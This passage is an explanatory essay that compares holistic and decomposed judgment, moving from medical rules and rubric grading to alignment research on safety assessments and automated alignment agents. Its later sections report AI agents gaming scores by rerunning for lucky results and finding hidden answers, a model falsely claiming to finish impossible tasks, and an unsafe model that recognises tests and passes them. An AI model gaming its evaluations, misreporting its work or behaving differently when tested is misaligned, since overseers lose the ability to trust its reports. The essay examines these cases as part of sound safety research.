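Even when doctors later learn who was ill, the choice between a diagnostic rule and doctors' own judgment can depend on values. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. A rule detects 97 of them but also sends 400 healthy people for a scan. Doctors using their own judgment detect 92 and send 250 healthy people. The rule misses five fewer patients but leads to 150 more unnecessary scans, so someone has to decide how many unnecessary scans are acceptable to avoid missing one patient. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) attributes differences between rules and doctors largely to how readily each calls a result positive, and concludes that the preferable method depends on the benefits and harms of correct and false alarms.

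### Putting off the overall judgment

In *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony proposed the Mediating Assessments Protocol, which applies lessons from hiring to decisions such as whether to buy another company. According to Principus' summary of the article, the protocol has three core elements: decision-makers list in advance the assessments they need, make each one independently and on the basis of facts, and evaluate the option as a whole only when all the assessments are complete. Kahneman told The Washington Post that one essential purpose was "to delay intuition".

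The official could use the procedure for the road charge. She would name her headings before seeing any results, ask a different person to score each one, and not discuss the charge itself until she had every score. Being pleased by the finding on pollution could then no longer make her read the report on trade more kindly. The drawback of this independence is that the person who studies poorer drivers wouldn't hear about the midnight bus from the person who studies trade.

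The evidence for the procedure is mostly indirect. Kahneman and his co-authors say they draw inspiration from research on hiring, and one of their headings is "Strategic Options Are Like Job Candidates". The two are alike in some ways, since people have to weigh several qualities of each and can easily decide on a first impression. But an employer who hires 200 people a year can find out which scores predicted good work. A company that makes one large acquisition in five years has too few cases to do this, and it never learns how the companies it rejected would have turned out under its ownership.

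The last step of the procedure, in which people form an overall view of the separate assessments, also conflicts somewhat with the research. In the hiring studies, experts who combined scores this way did worse than a sum of the scores. Perhaps people do better when they have waited and can see all the scores together. Kuncel and colleagues would probably advise the official to fix the weights in advance. When there is too little data to estimate weights, they recommend that experts set them and a formula apply them.

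A later text by Kahneman and Sibony, *The Mediating Assessments Protocol*, presents the procedure mainly as a way to reduce noise, meaning random variation in judgments. It also says the method applies to any plan that must be evaluated on several dimensions, which would include the road charge. Noise is a sensible target for such decisions because people can measure it without knowing the right answer. If two equally well-informed officials score the same report on trade at 3 and 8, at least one of them is wrong by 2.5 points or more, whatever the correct score is.

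### Grading answers by criteria

AI developers also choose between an overall impression and separate scores when they grade language models' answers. HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 conversations about health. For each conversation, doctors wrote criteria describing what a reply should include or avoid, and gave each one between −10 and 10 points. A language model then checks which criteria a reply meets. The reply's score is its total points divided by the maximum possible.

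Suppose a man writes that he has had chest pain for an hour and that his left arm feels numb. A doctor who has seen the whole conversation might give a reply 10 points for telling him to call an ambulance, 4 for asking what medicines he takes, and −8 for suggesting that he wait until morning. Judging whether the reply is good overall requires medical training and a sense of what matters most in this case. Someone with neither can still check whether it tells him to call an ambulance, and the doctor has decided in advance how many points that should earn. The blueprint for the Carleson project relied on the same kind of preparation.

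Developers can use such lists to train models as well as test them. In "Rubrics as Rewards" (2025), Anisha Gunjal and colleagues proposed rewarding a model according to the criteria its answer meets. Developers can then train models on questions where no program can check whether an answer is correct.

But training rewards the model for satisfying the list, which covers only part of what the doctor cares about. A model could earn every point with a reply that mentions 20 possible causes, asks about every medicine, and doesn't tell the man to call an ambulance until the fourteenth paragraph. The doctor can add a penalty for burying urgent advice, but, like the official's definition of an acceptable burden, the list may soon need another change. Job candidates can also learn what interviewers look for, but an employer later sees how they work.

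Grades are usually checked against the opinions of other experts. If several doctors independently agree that a reply meets a criterion, that is a good reason to trust the grade but a weaker reason to trust the criterion, since doctors who trained from the same textbooks may all leave out the same thing. Researchers could in principle follow patients to see which medical advice helped, but they have no similar way to test an answer about whether a road charge is fair.

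### When no outcome arrives

To see which method was more accurate, researchers checked estimates against an almanac and hiring predictions against the candidates' later job performance. Job performance often meant supervisors' ratings, so in those cases the rule was better than the experts at predicting another person's judgment. This was still a real test, because the supervisors had watched the candidates work and the experts had not.

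Suppose the city brings in the charge. Two years later, childhood asthma in the centre has fallen by 15% and 300 cleaners have given up their jobs. Even if supporters and opponents both predicted these numbers correctly, they can still disagree about whether the charge was fair. No later event settles that question the way the arrival of 66.5 million postcards settled the other one.

Some of the results still apply to the official's decision, because it depends on many quantities that she could estimate in parts, such as how many night workers drive into the centre. She can use the research to improve these estimates, for example by watching for errors that all go in the same direction.

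She may also be able to tell whether a split is helping before she knows the answer. MacGregor and Armstrong recommend comparing how much people disagree when they estimate the whole and when they estimate in parts, and splitting only if it reduces the disagreement. In their own experiment, following this test would have led to the more accurate method for nine of the ten quantities. The exception was car accidents. People who guessed the total agreed with each other more closely than those who worked in parts, but their agreement reflected a shared error. Three quarters of them guessed less than about 1.5 million, and the true figure was 24.1 million. Without the almanac, the researchers would have followed the test and kept the worse method. Questions of fairness have no almanac, so researchers couldn't check any of the test's results.

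Consistency is also valuable when there is no known outcome to check a judgment against. If the official approves one scheme and rejects another that differs only in the name of the city, she has made a mistake by her own standards, and a fixed rule would have prevented it. But a perfectly consistent rule can still be bad, such as one that rejects every scheme.

Whether a rule would improve the official's decisions depends mainly on *C*, the value of her departures from her usual weights. Suppose she normally gives an extra £1,000 cost the same weight whoever pays it, but after reading about a cleaner whose rent has just gone up, she gives it three times that weight. Defenders of holism would say that she may have noticed a fact that changes how much the cost matters. A psychologist who has read the hiring studies would suspect that she was influenced by how vivid the story was, or by reading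 it late in the day. In hiring, researchers could test such suspicions against how the candidates later performed, and they found that departures of this kind were mostly noise. To do the same for the official, they would need a measure of fairness that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of cases like the cleaner's.

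## Alignment research as a test of the objection

On this objection, alignment research resembles policy and ethics in mostly lacking precise statements, explicit dependencies and mechanical verification. But some questions in alignment research, unlike disputes about fairness, can be settled by a result. For example, a researcher who wants a language model to flatter its users less can count how often it does so before and after a change in its training. For other questions, the result would come too late. It would be unsafe to give a very capable model power in order to see whether it would misuse that power.

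### Three ways to tell whether research is good

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds by how people can tell whether it is good. Alignment research includes all three.

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | They check whether a measured quantity improved | Making a model cheat on its tasks less often |
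| Normal science | They use experiments, predictions and formal methods | Finding that models trained on insecure code become notably misaligned |
| Conceptual research | They think about it and argue | Working out how a future model might come to deceive its developers |

Carlsmith groups mathematics with physics and biology as normal science, because people have a good record of judging whether a piece of mathematics is correct, even without a proof assistant. Biologists have no program that checks their reasoning, yet they agree about a great deal because they can test hypotheses against new data. This is a good reason to doubt the objection's fourth premise, that nothing else substitutes well enough for the three properties. Experiments can do much of the checking, though they do it less well where researchers have poor access to what they study, as Carlsmith thinks is true of neuroscientists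 and economists. Alignment researchers have better access than either, since they can rerun a model as often as they like and look inside it.

The division depends on how people can test a piece of work, not on how much imagination it took. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but physicists could test its predictions, so Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research. He does count the 2018 papers that proposed amplification and debate, because readers at the time could do little more than think about whether the methods would work. Researchers have since tried versions of debate on language models, so work can become testable later. But that doesn't help people who have to act on the work before then, such as a developer deciding whether to release a model.

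People have a much weaker record of judging conceptual research. Philosophers and political opponents may disagree for generations, with no experiment to settle the dispute. Carlsmith adds that philosophers often agree about which papers are good even when they disagree about the answers, but he still considers the lack of consensus a reason for pessimism.

He is more hopeful about the field as a whole, because research that people can check may help with research that they can't. Developers could first have AI systems do experimental work, which is easier to judge, and then use them to run a very large number of experiments on methods of supervision, including debate. For example, developers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data. They could then ask physicists who don't know string theory to reach those results with the model's help, and see which method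 of supervision leads them to the right answers. A method that worked in many such fields would deserve some trust where nobody knows the answer.

This is a sensible plan, but it involves the same leap as the argument from mathematics. String theorists can say which answers were right, so we should expect the method to succeed in string theory whether or not it also works on conceptual questions. Carlsmith acknowledges that such experiments are harder to run in philosophy or politics. He suggests using narrower questions on which philosophers mostly agree, such as whether an objection is strong.

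Carlsmith is also cautiously optimistic that developers can build an AI system as good as the best human alignment researchers without any major conceptual advance. But he thinks the case for trusting such a system would be partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine the results of many different experiments into one estimate of the risk.

### Is the next model safe?

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) examine that last step in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. All four work at the UK's AI Security Institute, and one of them, Geoffrey Irving, also co-wrote the original debate proposal. They consider a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of alignment research, and each generation helps to judge whether the next is safe. The research leads to an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is not scheming, or strategically pursuing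 a hidden objective. They argue that even if the agents doing the research are not scheming, the assessment could look convincing and be disastrously wrong.

Their argument starts by placing tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks include proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a research paper implies, have no clear criteria of success, and reasonable experts may disagree on them. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people easily recognise a bus in a picture, though hardly anyone could define exactly what makes the picture show one. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when human judgment is also systematically flawed.

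Bowkis and colleagues give an example of such flawed judgment from the history of physics. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, without good evidence, that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether. They gave up the idea only after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. They could correct the mistake because they could keep testing their ideas. A developer who wrongly judges a model safe, by contrast, may release it, and may learn of the mistake only from the harm it does.

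Alignment researchers can't measure directly what they want to know, so they study substitutes. They test whether a model is honest in invented situations, look for signs of deception in its internal activity, or train a weaker model to have a flaw and see whether their methods find it. These tests may be quite precise, but researchers then have to make an imprecise judgment about what the results imply for a different and more capable model.

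Human researchers make mistakes in such inferences too. Bowkis and colleagues expect the mistakes of AI agents to be harder to find, partly because developers train the agents on human approval, which removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model under test what the test is about. Current models already misreport their work on hard tasks. GPT-5.5 claimed to have completed impossible programming tasks in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, but they worry about later models and harder tasks.

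#### Parts that still need judgment

Bowkis and colleagues consider two ways to train agents for fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. Developers could train them on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over. For instance, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests and then be asked to design new ones. But developers can't measure whether the skill has carried over unless they can already judge the harder task. They could instead split the harder task into parts that people can judge, but Bowkis and colleagues see two obstacles to this.

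Some parts of a safety assessment will be fuzzy as well. Suppose a team trained a small model to hide a goal and then showed that their method could detect it. To use this result in an assessment, someone has to decide how relevant it is to a new model that may be a hundred times larger and that nobody trained to hide anything. Experts may disagree, and a mistake would invalidate every assessment that relies on the experiment. According to Bowkis and colleagues, the proposals for debate and amplification assume that one person can judge each part clearly and correctly.

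Bowkis and colleagues concede, however, that decomposition is still useful as long as each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole. The parts therefore don't have to resemble lemmas. "How relevant is this experiment to the new model?" is a hard question, but it is probably easier than "Is the new model safe?", and a developer who answers it carefully may do better than one who forms an overall impression. Bowkis and colleagues leave open how often the parts are easier to judge in alignment research.

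The studies of estimation in parts support the concession, because splitting often helped even though nobody proved any of the steps. But MacGregor and Armstrong's warning about errors that all go in the same direction may also apply to alignment research.

#### Answers that depend on each other

The other obstacle is recombining the answers. Debate, as Irving and his co-authors first described it, breaks a claim down into a deductive argument, in which the conclusion is true if all the parts are. In a safety assessment, each part is instead a probability, such as how likely the model is to answer a certain type of question honestly given one study. These probabilities are correlated, because the studies share methods and assumptions, the agents share training data, and the human reviewers share biases. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing methods of scalable oversight have no satisfactory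 way to combine them. Prover-estimator debate works with probabilities, but it takes the procedure for combining them as given.

### Ten clean results

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next model isn't scheming. If all ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, the true risk may be much higher than it seems. They give no figures, but made-up ones show how large the effect can be.

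Suppose a developer thinks a new model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and ten teams each test it. A safe model passes every test. All ten teams assume that an unsafe model would behave the same way in a test as in use, and this assumption has an 80% chance of being true. If it is true, an unsafe model has a 50% chance of passing each test, independently of the others. If it is false, an unsafe model recognises the tests and passes them all.

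All ten results are clean. Each team can correctly report that an unsafe model would have passed its own test with probability

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6.

If the developer treats the tests as independent, the chance that an unsafe model passes all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006. A safe model passes with probability 1. Starting from even odds, the probability that the model is unsafe is then

0.006 / (1 + 0.006) ≈ 0.6%.

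But the ten tests share the assumption, so it can fail for all of them at once. The correct chance that an unsafe model passes all ten is

0.8 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.2 × 1 ≈ 0.201,

and the probability that the model is unsafe is

0.201 / (1 + 0.201) ≈ 17%.

The risk is almost 28 times as high as the developer thinks. Further tests of the same kind make the difference larger.

| Clean results | Chance the model is unsafe, if the tests were independent | Correct chance |
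|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 17.8% | 23.1% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 16.7% |
| 100 | Practically 0% | 16.7% |

None of the ten teams made a mistake, so a reviewer who checked each report separately would find nothing wrong. The error arises only when someone combines the reports. A finished proof doesn't have this problem. If ten of its steps use the same true lemma, all ten are sound, and nobody becomes more confident in the theorem because the lemma appears ten times.

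If the developer knows about the shared assumption, she can still split the question by making the dependency explicit, as a mathematician would. She asks each team how likely an unsafe model would be to pass its test if the assumption were true, and how likely if it were false. The answers are 50% and 100%. She asks someone else how likely the assumption is to be true. She can then calculate the answer from these probabilities, and no team needs to know what the others did.

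She can also use it to decide what to study next. If the model is unsafe despite ten clean results, there is a 99.6% chance that the assumption was false, so ninety more tests of the same kind would be almost worthless. A single test of a different kind would be more useful. If an unsafe model passes that test half the time, whether or not the assumption is true, a clean result would reduce the risk that the model is unsafe from 17% to 9%.

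All of this requires that somebody has thought of the assumption. Bowkis and colleagues expect that some correlations will be easy to spot, such as two papers using the same technique, while others will stay unknown. Comparing papers two at a time may also miss correlations. Suppose either exactly one of three studies is flawed or all three are, and the four possible cases are equally likely. Each study then has a 50% chance of being flawed, and any two of them are independent. Yet the chance that all three are flawed is 25%, twice what it would be if all three were independent. Correlations can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to interfere with its own training, every study that assumed this was impossible fails at the same time.

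A developer could avoid some of the difficulty by relying on a few key papers, since fewer papers can be correlated in fewer ways. But then she has to trust whoever chose them, and if an agent did, she is relying on its judgment about what matters. Bowkis and colleagues also cite safety engineers' proposals for networks that record how pieces of evidence depend on each other, and suggest testing AI agents on forecasts of related events, since the outcomes will show whether the agents combined the probabilities correctly.

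Their paper makes an argument and contains no experiment, so it doesn't estimate how often correlated errors would mislead a real developer. In the example, the correct answer is 17% only because the assumption had a 20% chance of being false. If that chance were 1%, the risk after ten clean results would be about 1%. Whether the obstacle is serious in practice therefore depends on how doubtful the shared assumptions are, which is itself a judgment about a fuzzy question.

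### AI agents as alignment researchers

In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, working with Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, tested how well AI agents can do some alignment research themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, they gave a team of Claude agents an open problem called weak-to-strong supervision. The agents have to find a way to train a stronger model with only a small, weak model as its teacher. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

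The score is the share of the performance gap that the agents recover:

gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best accuracy − teacher's accuracy).

Here the best accuracy is what the student reaches when it learns from the correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the best accuracy is 80%, and the student reaches 75%, then the fraction of the gap recovered is 15/20, or 0.75.

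Wen and colleagues chose this problem largely because it has such a score, which most alignment research doesn't. The agents could propose a method, run it and learn whether it had worked without waiting for a person to assess it. The researchers hope that giving well-specified problems to agents will leave people more time for vague ones.

In the main test, the models had to predict which of two replies in a chat people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents working in parallel recovered 0.97 within five days. Their work took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000. The result is impressive, but the comparison isn't even. The agents could invent new methods. They could also submit unlimited attempts to the test that produced the score, so some of the 0.97 may reflect a good fit to that particular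 test.

Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the agents' ideas on mathematics and programming, where the models had to judge whether a solution was correct. The agents' best idea worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on programming, apparently because it relied heavily on the student model's predictions without training, which were much weaker on programming. When the researchers tried one of the agents' top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, it improved performance by 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect they applied it poorly, but they also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and data the agents developed them on.

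The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. They picked up on accidental patterns in the data, kept the luckiest of many runs, and found indirect ways to learn the hidden answers. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers tried to block them. Mathematics and programming were especially vulnerable because their answers are easy to check. An agent can often work out for itself whether a program or a calculation is correct, and then its score no longer shows that the student learned anything from a weak teacher. This made the two subjects a worse test of supervision, so the researchers used chat replies for the main search.

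#### Dividing the agents' work

The two Anthropic projects do not directly test the factored cognition hypothesis, because every agent saw the whole problem and could read the others' findings. But Wen and colleagues did find that giving each agent a different, loosely described starting direction made the team faster and more successful. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches.

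Tighter planning worsened the agents' results. When the researchers prescribed a sequence of steps, from proposing an idea to planning, coding, testing and analysing, the agents did worse than when left to themselves. Without the sequence, agents with an uncertain idea would first run a small experiment to see whether the idea was worth pursuing. With it, they rushed through planning and into a full-scale run. A long list of specific ideas drawn up in advance also led to much worse results. These findings come from development runs that the researchers did not repeat at full scale. They fit the earlier suspicion that the search for an answer is harder to divide than the finished argument.

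#### Ten ways for a model to misbehave

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported a broader study of ten kinds of misbehaviour that public tests can already measure, including deception, flattery, leaking private information and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for a training method that would reduce the problem in a small open model.

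For each problem, Chen and colleagues scored methods on three to five tests and combined the scores by a fixed rule. They calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score a method had closed on each test, then took the geometric mean. If a method closes 80% of the distance on two tests and none on a third, the ordinary average is 53% but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent can't succeed by neglecting a test. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The rule is as explicit as anything in a proof, but choosing it required judgment.

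For all ten problems, the agents' top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for follow-up still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Models trained with these methods also did better than the untrained model in nearly all the simulated conversations in which another AI system tried to provoke bad behaviour. When the agents worked with only one test, the improvement did not carry over. Several different tests seem to have been necessary, as the calculation with ten clean results would suggest.

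Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the ten problems, giving them up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, and the agents overtook the people after 6.4 hours on average. But Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference to their results.

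Another experiment was closer to the case Bowkis and colleagues have in mind, in which an AI system helps align a more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's score in the simulated conversations to 65%. The version Anthropic released scored 72%.

Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, as attempts to cheat. Most were reruns of the same method in the hope of a lucky score, and none was among the methods that Chen and colleagues reported for the ten problems. However, Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, approved the code and reviewed the suspected cheating. It may miss the same kinds of cheating in all three roles, so the true number could be higher.

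The researchers considered these problems fairly safe to automate because a test, rather than a fallible person, decides whether a method works. A test can decide whether a score improved, but whether a better score means that a model will behave well in use is the kind of question that Bowkis and colleagues call fuzzy. Chen and colleagues agree that the tests are only substitutes, and say that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

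### Can anyone isolate the fuzzy part?

In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike makes a case for optimism that fits these experiments well. Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic and worked on the weak-to-strong study, argues that people only need to build a system that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. They don't have to align a superhuman system themselves. He also thinks researchers have found ways to measure progress in many parts of the field. In other parts, he suggests, they could write down criteria for good work, let the agents aim for them, and revise the criteria until they are hard to game.

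Leike says his team spent a good part of 2025 trying to supervise hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks they had answers for don't benefit from reasoning. This would fit Sprague and colleagues' finding that writing out steps hardly helped outside mathematics, logic and symbolic tasks. If he is right, researchers may have trouble finding fuzzy test questions that both need to be split into parts and have known answers.

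He thinks automated research could still succeed. Agents that are bad at choosing promising ideas could try many and keep the ones that work, and they could repeat the most interesting experiments many times. He says decisions that depend on taste take up only a small part of researchers' time. Repeating an experiment protects against chance errors, but if the same model repeats it with the same assumptions, the repetitions do little to reduce the risk, like the ninety extra tests in the calculation.

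Jacob Pfau, who also co-wrote the AI Security Institute paper, replied in a comment under Leike's essay. He argued that fuzzy judgment is spread throughout research, so it can't be isolated and audited. An agent that writes the code for an experiment makes dozens of small decisions, such as how to organise the code so that others can read it, what to plot, and which patterns are interesting enough to mention. Even when the task looks crisp, these decisions determine what a reader sees, and checking them all is impractical. He also argued that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes and criticise each other. If one model, or a few closely related ones, did most of the research, that protection would be much weaker.

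Leike agreed that correlated errors are a real concern. He expected people to keep reviewing the important results as automation spreads, which would let them notice such errors and tell the agents to avoid them. He thought most of the small decisions don't matter very much. He also conceded that improving models' performance on fuzzy tasks remains one of the plan's weakest points.

Pfau's argument bears directly on decomposition, because a supervisor who splits a project into crisp and fuzzy parts needs the crisp parts to be free of judgment. A mathematician also makes dozens of choices about notation, order and method, but if Lean accepts the proof of a correctly stated theorem, none of them can make the theorem false. In an experiment, such choices can mislead the reader even when the code is faultless. For example, if the agent plots average behaviour and leaves out the three conversations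 in which the model lied, the reader may draw the wrong conclusion.

Much of the disagreement is about whether people can tell in advance which decisions matter. Suppose an experiment involves 60 small decisions, each with a 1% chance of being a serious mistake, and a reviewer has time to examine six. If she picks them at random, the chance that the experiment contains an undetected serious mistake falls only from 45% to 42%. If only six of the 60 could do real damage and she knows which they are, she can examine all of them. Leike may well be right that few decisions matter, but the reviewer has to recognise those few, which probably requires understanding the whole experiment.

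Pfau expects this to become harder as agents gain experience. People with many years in a field often know which ideas are worth pursuing without being able to say why. An agent that does several papers' worth of work a week could develop such instincts much faster, and about experiments that no person has had time to read. Developers would then have to let the agent's instincts guide the research or insist on reasons they can follow. Pfau thinks insisting on reasons would sacrifice much of the speed that made automation attractive.
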